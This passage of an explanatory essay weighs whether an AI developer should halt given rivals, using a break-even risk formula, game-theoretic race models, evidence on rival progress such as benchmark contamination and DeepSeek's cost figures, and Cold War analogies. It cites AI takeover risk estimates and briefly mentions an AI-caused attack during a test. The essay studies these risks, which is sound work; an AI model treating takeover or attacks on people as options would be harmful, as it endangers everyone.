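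But a halt could also speed rivals up. Customers and staff might move to a competitor, and the reason for the halt might encourage rivals. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival also learns that the laboratory has probably made progress, and may make its own next big investment sooner. As a real example, Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A company that stopped because its new model was too dangerous would send a similar signal, and rivals could catch up more easily because it had stopped.

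Two of Ding's results are more reassuring. If the laboratory's lead is too big to overcome, the news discourages the rival. And if a laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will publish only warnings that lower the overall risk, even after counting the rival's acceleration. A subsidy for warnings can undo this second result, because it gives the laboratory another reason to publish.

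### A break-even rule

One can combine most of these considerations in a single inequality. Let $r_0$ be the chance of catastrophe if the developer continues, and $r_1$ the chance after a halt that it uses well and during which nobody overtakes. Let $r_R$ be the chance if a rival does overtake, and $q$ the probability of that happening during the halt. The risk from halting is then

$$(1-q)\,r_1 + q\,r_R.$$

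If $r_R$ is greater than $r_1$, this is lower than $r_0$ when

$$q < \frac{r_0 - r_1}{r_R - r_1}.$$

Suppose the risk is 20% if the developer continues, 10% if it halts and uses the time well, and 30% if it halts and a rival overtakes it. Halting then lowers the risk as long as the chance of being overtaken is below (20 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 50%, even though being overtaken would make the risk three times as high as a successful halt.

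The limit moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Highest acceptable chance of being overtaken |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The halt achieves little, and risk falls only to 18% | 17% |
| The rival is no more dangerous than the developer (20%) | 100% |
| The rival is far more dangerous (60%) | 20% |

Carlsmith's numbers give a threshold of (50 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 80%. This agrees with his own reasoning that rushing is better only when the competitor is certain or quite close to certain to rush and win.

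The case for slowing down looks stronger still in the AI Futures Project's example from August, in which pacing cuts the risk of takeover from 75% to 40%. Even if a Chinese lead meant certain catastrophe, the limit would be 35/60, or about 58%. People who expect a very high risk from continuing therefore have the least reason to worry about rivals, provided they also think the extra time would help. For someone who thinks a halt would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, the limit is 5% if the rival's risk is 21%.

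The length of the halt affects both $r_1$ and $q$, so a good argument against a long halt may not apply to a short one. In the original example, if three months of work cut the risk to 16%, with a 5% chance of a rival overtaking, the total risk would be about 17%, which is better than continuing. If a year of work cut the risk to 10%, but with a 60% chance of a rival overtaking, the total would be 22%, which is worse than continuing.

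### What the rule leaves out

This calculation counts only catastrophes. If a rival's success would also be bad, the limit falls. Let $v$ be how bad that success would be, on a scale where 0 means no worse than the developer's own success and 1 means as bad as a catastrophe. The calculation then uses $r_R + (1-r_R)v$ in place of $r_R$. If $v$ is 0.5, the limit in the original example drops from 50% to 18%, and if $v$ is 1, it drops to 11%. Disagreement about $v$ is the most important reason two people who agree about all the technical risks can still disagree about stopping.

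Delay also has downsides. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would end both, a halt has to reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. About 1.5% of people alive today would die during a two-year halt, which would lower the 50% limit to about 43%. Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive now, favours delays of a few years at most. In such models, the value of a delay depends mainly on how quickly the risk falls during it, even if the risk starts at 99%.

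With several rivals, $q$ is the chance that at least one of them overtakes. Three rivals with independent chances of 20% each give a combined chance of 49%, which is almost at the limit in the example. $r_R$ should then be an average over the rivals, weighted by how likely each is to end up in front.

Finally, a halt changes the rival's behaviour, so $q$ and $r_R$ aren't fixed. A halt would leave the rival less to copy or steal, which suggests that $q$ would be smaller than a forecast based on the rival's current speed, while Ding's model suggests it could be larger. The rival may also become less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of risky technology races, implies that when the two sides are only moderately hostile, the one behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, which a long enough halt would allow.

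### Racing to the precipice

Economists and philosophers have built models in which rivals choose their own level of caution. In the best known, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

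A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team succeeds. The number $e$ is called "enmity" and corresponds to $v$ above. At $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum $\mu$, the more skill matters and the less a team can gain on its competitors by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level $s$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But if it was going to win anyway, which has a chance of $1/n$ with $n$ teams, it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

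$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. In the second situation, each team knows only its own capability $x$ and chooses $s = x/(en-e+1)$, so weak teams take more risks. In the third, everyone knows everything. The winner's safety level is then $\Delta/e$, again up to 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team. At full enmity the leader gives up exactly as much capability as it can without losing, which is what Carlsmith means by burning a lead.

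For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. In the second and fourth rows, it is higher when they know both than when they know only their own. For example, two strong teams in the setting of the second row might have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.95 and runs a 5% risk. If the leader learns that its rival is only 0.1 behind, it cuts its safety level to 0.1 and runs a 90% risk.

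Knowing a rival's capability can also lower the risk. With capabilities of 1 and 0.1, the leader runs a 50% risk if it knows only its own capability, and 10% once it knows how far ahead it is. On average, though, this knowledge raises the risk in that setting, because two teams are close fairly often, whereas a weak team can win only if both are weak. When enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the third row, openness is safer.

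In the model, a small lead makes the leader careless, which supports part of the argument about rivals. The model also implies that a false report that a rival is close behind can be dangerous. But the results depend heavily on the assumptions that each team chooses once and that the highest score always wins.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but let the weaker side sometimes win. If two states have net performance $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

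$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}.$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. $m$ measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if $m$ is 1, 65% if $m$ is 6 and over 99% if $m$ is 50. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

When luck plays a large part in a race, a state gains little by cutting corners against a close rival, so the main danger of openness shrinks. Openness still has the benefit that a state that learns it is far behind may give up the race. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy when $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Knowing nothing about capabilities is still never riskier than knowing only one's own.

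They illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US built up its own missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the US had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviets had only 4. Better information might have prevented much of that race. The launch of Sputnik, however, was public evidence that a close rival had moved ahead, and it started the space race. These cases help explain the model but are weak evidence for it, because there is only one for each combination of openness and distance, and they differed in many other ways.

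AI could be on either side of the line. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the remaining steps become predictable, as the race for the atomic bomb did between 1940 and 1942. The steady rise in METR's time horizons suggests that AI progress is already fairly predictable, and recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one. If so, publishing exactly how close the companies are might do more harm now than in 2023.

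Two of their extensions bear on the claim that a careful leader can keep everyone safe. In the first, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, and both sides invest less in safety because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. The Hugging Face attack suggests that this applies to AI, since it happened during a test, before anyone had won the race. In the second, a democracy racing an autocracy that cares less about disasters invests less in safety than it would against another democracy. A more dangerous rival therefore makes the leading developer more dangerous too, so anyone using the break-even rule should raise $r_0$ along with $r_R$.

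### When rivals can respond

In the models discussed so far, each side chooses its level of caution once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to top speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed $g$, measured as a fraction of that top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

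If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate $a$. If both keep pace with safety knowledge, profits grow at only $ga$, but there is no risk. Starting level with each other and with safety, both firms are better off pacing when the hazard (the rate at which disasters would strike if they raced) is at least

$$(1-g)\,a.$$

For example, if racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the firms should prefer to pace once the hazard exceeds about 10% a year. Even then, each might break away in the hope of gaining. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of the two outcomes, only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable when it is moderate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. The firms in the model care only about profits. Developers who also minded harming other people would slow down at lower levels of danger.

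In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, pacing is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden inside a firm for a while, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Being able to see a rival's progress discourages betrayal because it lets a firm respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, seeing a rival close behind is a reason to gamble. Openness about internal models therefore looks more useful when companies have a continuing arrangement to slow down than when they are in a final sprint with no agreement.

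Under the pacing strategy, the leader may pause and wait even though the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. A leader in this model should expect to lose its lead by pausing, but may pause anyway because it prefers a tie to a disaster.

### When danger deters nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier result. In a simplified version, suppose that whoever deploys powerful AI causes a disaster with probability $p$, at a cost $D$ to everybody. The winner gets a prize $V$ if all goes well, and the loser gets nothing. If a rival is certain to deploy anyway, a developer compares

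$$(1-p)V - pD \quad\text{with}\quad -pD.$$

The disaster term $D$ appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. The developer should therefore race however large $D$ is, even in cases where racing has a negative expected value. Tan calls these cases the "suicide region" and shows that the region grows as the disaster gets worse.

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more hopeful result. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The results differ because players in the RAND model decide before the race begins, when each can still hold back if the other does, while Tan assumes the race is under way and the rival will accelerate. In the break-even rule, the simplified version sets $q$ to 100% and $r_R$ equal to $r_0$, so halting can't lower the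 risk. Those values fairly describe a company that is certain to lose, but using them assumes most of what the argument about rivals has to prove.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the prize stays the same. The months after the Hugging Face attack provide an early test. Several chief executives called for a slowdown and Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, which is slightly more restraint than Tan's argument implies. To slow the race, Tan suggests making developers liable for the damage they cause and sharing the winner's prize with the losers.

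*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. When the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good on average, because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part.

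Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, unlike Tan, let rivals adjust to what a firm does. According to UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the work, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. This contradicts the premise that a halt has no effect on rivals, but only if rivals believe the company has committed to it. A company that stops releasing models but keeps working in private gives them no reason to slow down.

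Even if rivals convincingly halted, a developer would still have some reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, harm that a developer imposes on others, and competition with rivals. An agreement with rivals deals mainly with the competition. A monopolist could still go too fast because it wants its profits soon and other people bear most of the risk.

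All of these models assume that developers calculate well, and there is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that being behind led players to take more risks, and that their opponent's behaviour also affected how much risk they took. These analyses were exploratory, and players risked only their own results, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone. If the pattern holds for companies, a developer that halts and then resumes in second place may be less careful than it was before.

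## What evidence about a rival's progress can and cannot show

The break-even rule needs two facts about a rival: how likely it is to overtake during a halt, and how dangerous it would be in front. Nobody can observe either one directly. People usually argue from the looser claim that "they are right behind us", which can mean at least seven things:

| The rival | Why it matters for a halt | What doesn't follow |
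|---|---|---|
| Has released models nearly as good as the leader's | The rival starts from at least this level | That its best models are as close |
| Has unreleased models nearly as good | This is its real starting point | That it can go on improving them quickly |
| Has nearly as much compute | It could go fast | That it uses the compute for capability research |
| Has equally skilled researchers | It can progress without copying | That it has enough chips |
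| Can train a similar model for less | More organisations could follow | That it spends less overall |
| Intends to race | It would use a halt to get ahead | That it is able to |
| Is careless about safety | Its success would be more dangerous | That it is close |

A company can have excellent researchers but too few chips, or plenty of chips but no wish to race. Yet people tend to treat a strong new model as proof that its maker has got around export controls, wants to win whatever the consequences, and doesn't care about safety.

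Care is probably the hardest of the seven to judge from outside. Anyone can test how readily a public model helps with dangerous requests, but those tests show little about how well the company guards its weights or what it lets its models do in-house.

### Test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a score measures how many of them a model gets right under particular conditions. If the questions are on the internet, a developer may train on them, deliberately or not. This is called contamination, and the model can then reproduce answers from its training data instead of working them out. Developers also choose which results to publish.

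In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, ran its own tests of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Someone considering a six-month halt might draw opposite conclusions from the two estimates.

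Some of CAISI's results explain the difference. Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model that V4 roughly equalled on DeepSeek's figures:

| Test | Are the questions public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 92% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges | Drawn from a public platform | 46% | 32% |
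| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench) | No | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Only a few outsiders may have seen them | 63% | 46% |

V4 did worst, relative to Opus, on the tests whose questions DeepSeek was least likely to have seen. Contamination would produce that pattern, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because V4 also trailed Opus by 14 points on hacking challenges from a public platform, where CAISI estimated V4's score from a sample. V4 may be weaker at hacking and unfamiliar puzzles, and DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited V4.

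The eight-month figure is also an average of five equally weighted subjects. V4 scored about the same as Opus on the science tests, so someone worried about help with biological weapons would get a different estimate of the gap from someone worried about cyberattacks.

CAISI isn't neutral. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on chips, and a long American lead suggests that those controls are working. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also found V4 cheaper to use than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, although an earlier CAISI evaluation had put DeepSeek's models behind on cost. An office that only wanted to make DeepSeek look bad would probably have left that finding out.

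METR's time horizons reflect real work better than exam scores do, but they mostly cover software tasks, so a rival could train heavily on those tasks and look more advanced than it is. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, can sometimes check a company's claims against the published design of its model, as it did with DeepSeek's training costs.

### Models that outsiders can't test

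CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models. A gap between public models depends partly on when each company chooses to release.

Suppose the leader's public models are eight months ahead of the rival's. If the leader keeps its models in-house for four months before releasing them and the rival releases immediately, the real gap is twelve months. If instead the leader releases immediately and the rival waits four months, the real gap is only four. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5 in June 2026, the best American models still available to the public were weaker, but the company's staff knew as much as they had the day before.

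Commentators may also compare what a company says its internal model can do with models its rivals already sell. The internal model may need months of work before anyone can use it reliably, and the rivals may have something better that they haven't mentioned. Even outsiders with good access have trouble here. METR, for example, could publish only part of what it learned at Anthropic in October.

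Open weights make a rival's progress much easier to assess. Because DeepSeek had published V4's weights, CAISI could run the model itself on cloud chips and didn't have to trust the company to give it the same model as everyone else. But a rival may also have models it hasn't released.

### Chips, leaks and secret reports

Analysts estimate a rival's compute from chip sales, shipments and the size and power supply of its data centres. These estimates show what a rival could do, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. They can also miss chips that a company rents abroad or has smuggled in.

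Chip estimates are most useful for ruling things out, because a developer can't do a training run that its chips are too slow for. However, training methods keep improving, so an ability that was out of a rival's reach in 2026 may be achievable by 2028.

The people who write a company's announcement know the truth but choose how much of it to tell. Announcements are most believable when they contain details that others can check, such as the model's weights or the number of chip-hours used. A leak may reveal what a company wanted to hide, but the leaker also chooses what to reveal. The meaning of a number can also change as people repeat it.

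Intelligence agencies can use spies, satellites and intercepted messages, so they may know things nobody else does. The public usually sees at most their conclusions, so it can't tell whether an estimate is based on a photograph or a guess.

### Who gains from a claim

Almost everyone who talks about rivals has a reason to get the distance wrong, and many have reasons to err in both directions:

| Who makes the claim | Reasons to make the rival look close | Reasons to make it look far behind |
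|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Win subsidies, resist regulation, tighten controls on foreign rivals | Reassure investors and customers |
| The rival itself | Raise money, recruit staff, please its government | Hide banned chips, avoid tighter controls |
| Chip seller | Argue that export controls have failed | Argue that more sales would be harmless |
| Government agency | Justify a bigger budget | Defend existing policy |
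| Campaigner for a pause | Argue that a treaty is urgent | Make a halt look cheap |

A claim that someone has a motive to make may still be true, but it is less informative because they would probably have made it even if it were false. An admission against someone's interests deserves more weight, as does a claim that an opponent has checked.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known misunderstanding about a rival's progress started with an accurate number. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a model whose performance was close to that of leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek (2024) reported that training it had taken 2.788 million hours on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the cost was

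$$2.788 \text{ million} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}.$$

DeepSeek's reported training cost covered only the final training run, priced at chip rental rates. It didn't include buying chips or paying staff, and DeepSeek explained that it also excluded earlier research and experiments.

Most investors noticed only after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A week later, their selling cut Nvidia's market value by $592.7 billion in one day, according to Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), an AFP report in Fortune, reported that DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million "developing its model" and contrasted this with the billions American companies had invested.

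This was wrong because the figure covered only one training run of V3, not the full development of R1. Lawfare pointed out that nobody outside the company knew at the time what R1 had cost. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, similarly confused two models, writing that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and is far too big for a laptop, though DeepSeek had also released much smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

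Amodei published the most detailed correction within days. He accepted the $6 million but objected to comparing it with whole companies' budgets. His own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The size of DeepSeek's advantage depends almost entirely on what one compares:

| Comparison | DeepSeek | American companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run with total investment, as reported | $5.6 million | Billions of dollars | Hundreds of times or more |
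| One training run with another | $5.6 million | A few tens of millions | Perhaps 4 to 10 times |
| Total advanced chips | Reportedly 50,000 | Perhaps 2 to 3 times as many | 2 to 3 times |

Amodei also argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the low cost was not unusual. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's model came out well after its American competitors and, in his view, was worse by the equivalent of about a factor of two in cost, so one would expect it to cost about an eighth as much. If Sonnet cost, say, $30 million, DeepSeek's run cost a bit less than a fifth as much, which is a smaller drop than that trend predicts. Even if costs fell only threefold a year, one would expect it to cost a sixth as much.

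In *DeepSeek Debates*, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis said it was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. If so, DeepSeek's famous training-cost figure is only about 1% of its hardware spending. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek lied. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* first said that "the cited numbers are not yet true", then added a note that this mostly referred to the public reaction, because DeepSeek had stated what the figure left out.

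Other critics did suspect that DeepSeek was hiding chips. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested that using the model's design. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

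operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have done about 1.5 × 10²⁵ in the 55 days it reported. They only had to work at about 23% of their full speed, so the story is physically possible, and Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting. The check has a gap, though. Anyone can verify the size of an open model, but outsiders have to take the company's word for the number of tokens.

Claims about DeepSeek's chips also changed as people repeated them. Kahn reported that Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, claimed DeepSeek had secretly obtained 50,000 H100s. Amodei repeated this in interviews, then corrected himself because the reports he had relied on described a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. He thought the correction didn't change much, which is fair for estimating how much compute DeepSeek had, but it matters a lot for judging whether export controls had failed.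 American rules had always barred the sale of H100s to China, so 50,000 of them would have meant smuggling on a huge scale, whereas Nvidia had been allowed to sell China the other two for at least some of the time. Amodei added that nobody could be sure of the total.

In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. Epoch AI had estimated $1 million from published details, which was about three times too high but not bad for that kind of calculation. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave both amounts, but its subheading gave $300,000 as the cost of the whole model. CTV News' headline, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, also left out V3. Readers had been given the same mistake eight months earlier, with a larger number.

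People also used the release to support opposite policies. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to be efficient. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued that the controls had become even more important. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) was more cautious about the cost reduction itself, which it called "perceived".

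DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was about cost, so it was of little use as evidence that a rival was right behind. Better evidence of DeepSeek's position came from Amodei, who put its model close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and from Epoch AI, which thought its methods were about six months behind.

### How much one piece of evidence should change

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival could overtake it during a six-month halt, and the rival then boasts about its progress. A rival that could overtake would almost certainly boast, say with 90% probability. But companies boast for many reasons, so suppose the probability is 60% even if the rival couldn't overtake.

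The simplest way to update is with odds. A 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3. Bayes' rule multiplies these by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true:

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1,$$

which is even odds, or 50%. Now suppose that the developer sees a favourable result from an independent test instead. Such a test might find the rival close 80% of the time if it could overtake and only 10% of the time if it couldn't. The odds become

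$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{0.8}{0.1} = \frac{16}{3},$$

or about 84%. The boast was more likely than the test result if the rival could overtake, and it still moved the estimate much less. What counts is how rarely the evidence appears when the claim is false.

In the main example for the break-even rule, continuing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a halt lowers the risk as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 50%:

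| What the developer learns | Chance that the rival could overtake | Risk if the developer halts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 40% | 18% |
| The rival boasts | 50% | 20% |
| The rival doesn't boast | 14% | 13% |
| The test finds the rival close | 84% | 27% |
| The test finds the rival isn't close | 13% | 13% |

The boast brings the developer exactly to the point where halting and continuing are equally risky, and the positive test goes well past it. In this example, silence from a rival that usually boasts is quite informative, though a rival with something to hide might stay silent on purpose.

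These figures assume that a rival able to overtake would do so. If there is only a 60% chance that it would try, the 84% falls to about 51%, and even after a positive test, the developer is almost at the limit. A developer that measures a rival's models but doesn't try to find out what the rival intends may therefore make the wrong decision.

A developer can also easily count the same evidence twice. If two newspapers repeat one boast and the developer treats them as separate sources, its estimate rises to 60%. A third newspaper raises it to 69%, although the developer has learned nothing new since the first report. Anyone who heard the claim about 50,000 chips from both Wang and Amodei could have made this mistake.

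Whether evidence is worth collecting depends on the limit. If the halt would achieve so little that the limit is 17%, a developer starting at 40% should already continue, and only reassuring news could change that, not a boast or a positive test. If the limit is 80%, as Carlsmith's example implied, the boast makes no difference, but the positive test is just about enough to change the decision.

All of these probabilities are invented, and a real developer would have to guess them. The guess about false alarms matters most. If the test wrongly shows a distant rival as close 30% of the time instead of 10%, a positive result raises the probability of a close rival to only 64%. Contaminated benchmarks would increase false alarms in this way without anyone noticing.

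### The German atomic bomb

Governments have judged rivals' secret work before. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in Berlin that uranium atoms can split. In August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that this could lead to extremely powerful bombs. He pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. Many of the physicists who later built the American bomb had fled Europe. They knew how good their former colleagues were and feared that Germany was ahead.

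In 1939 it was reasonable to take the possibility of a German atomic bomb seriously. But the evidence was about skill and raw materials, and a bomb also needed an enormous industrial effort, which Germany never made. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not arrive in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The physicists kept trying to build a small reactor but had not achieved a chain reaction when the war ended.

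A race can continue after the rival that started it has dropped out. In November 1944, Allied investigators learned from papers captured in Strasbourg how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, their scientific leader, described the search in *Alsos* (1947). The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project when he heard that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone else left. The US tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, including the war with Japan.

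### The missile gap

Americans believed in a missile gap partly because of Khrushchev's boasts, but also because the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. American intelligence followed the missile tests well and had a fair idea of what the missile could do, but it knew very little about how many the Soviets were making.

The analysts gave numbers anyway, because military planners needed them. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces how the forecasts changed. In December 1957, the analysts allowed for 500 operational Soviet missiles by mid-1961 at the latest. By February 1960, they forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961, with much better evidence, they estimated 10 to 25, which was still somewhat too high.

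The American analysts' main mistake was to assume that the Soviets would build as many missiles as they could. In about 1958, Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few of their first missiles, which were very cumbersome, and wait for a better design. The analysts also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence for missile sites didn't mean there were none. That was sensible while they could see only a little of the country, but it meant that finding nothing could never lower their estimate.

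Self-interest further distorted estimates of the Soviet missile force. Bird and Bird show in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which stood to gain most if the Soviet force was large. In 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviets to have about 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Officials leaked secret estimates selectively, and politicians and the press exaggerated them. The United States was probably ahead in missiles as early as 1959.

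Satellites settled most of the argument. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. The Air Force still disagreed with the lower estimate in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). It put the number at about 50 launchers, partly because the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But one would also expect an aggressive policy from a government that was bluffing.

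The new evidence did strongly support the agencies' existing estimate of the Soviet force of medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The opposite mistake is more uncomfortable for supporters of a pause. In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to a separate ban on such weapons in 1971. It signed the treaty in 1972, so both rivals had formally stopped.

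At about the same time, Soviet leaders secretly decided to use genetic engineering to expand their own biological weapons work (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian business. Western governments had some warning. An outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and American officials suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible.

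The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Pasechnik described a network of secret laboratories with several thousand staff (Wright, 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*). CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* says the programme was ten times as large as Western experts had believed, though it's hard to know how anyone would measure that. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest ever undertaken. Ken Alibek, another senior defector, wrote of hundreds of tons of anthrax. President Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

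Nearly all public knowledge of it comes from insiders like these. Even they could not fully explain why Soviet leaders had ordered the work, because, as Zilinskas notes, Biopreparat's managers weren't senior enough to know.

American intelligence reported missiles that didn't exist but also missed most of a real biological weapons programme, so the history doesn't justify lowering every estimate of a rival. The errors differed partly because a missile complex is large and recognisable from above, whereas a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. In the earlier calculation, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance of a hidden programme from 40% to 13%. If a search would detect such a programme only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to just 35%, even if the search never raises a false alarm.

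The United States gave up biological weapons while it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An AI developer that halts and misjudges a secretive rival may have no comparable protection.

### Questions to ask about any claim that a rival is close

- Is the claim about released models, unreleased models, compute, skill, cost, intentions or care?
- Does it compare like with like, such as one training run with another, or public models with public models?
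- Who made the measurement, and could the rival have prepared for the test or chosen which results to publish?
- What does the person making the claim gain if others believe it?
- How likely would the same evidence be if the rival were far behind?
- Do several reports come from separate sources, or are they repeating one?
- If nobody has found any sign of a rival's programme, would the search have found it?
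- Would the answer change the decision, or is the chance of being overtaken already far above or below the limit?

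## How far China is behind the United States, and whether the lead is enough to slow down

Most published estimates put the best Chinese models of 2026 between two and eight months behind the best American ones. A lead that short makes an American slowdown look risky. But China had only about a ninth of America's AI compute, which suggests that the United States could slow down and still keep its lead.

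### Months behind

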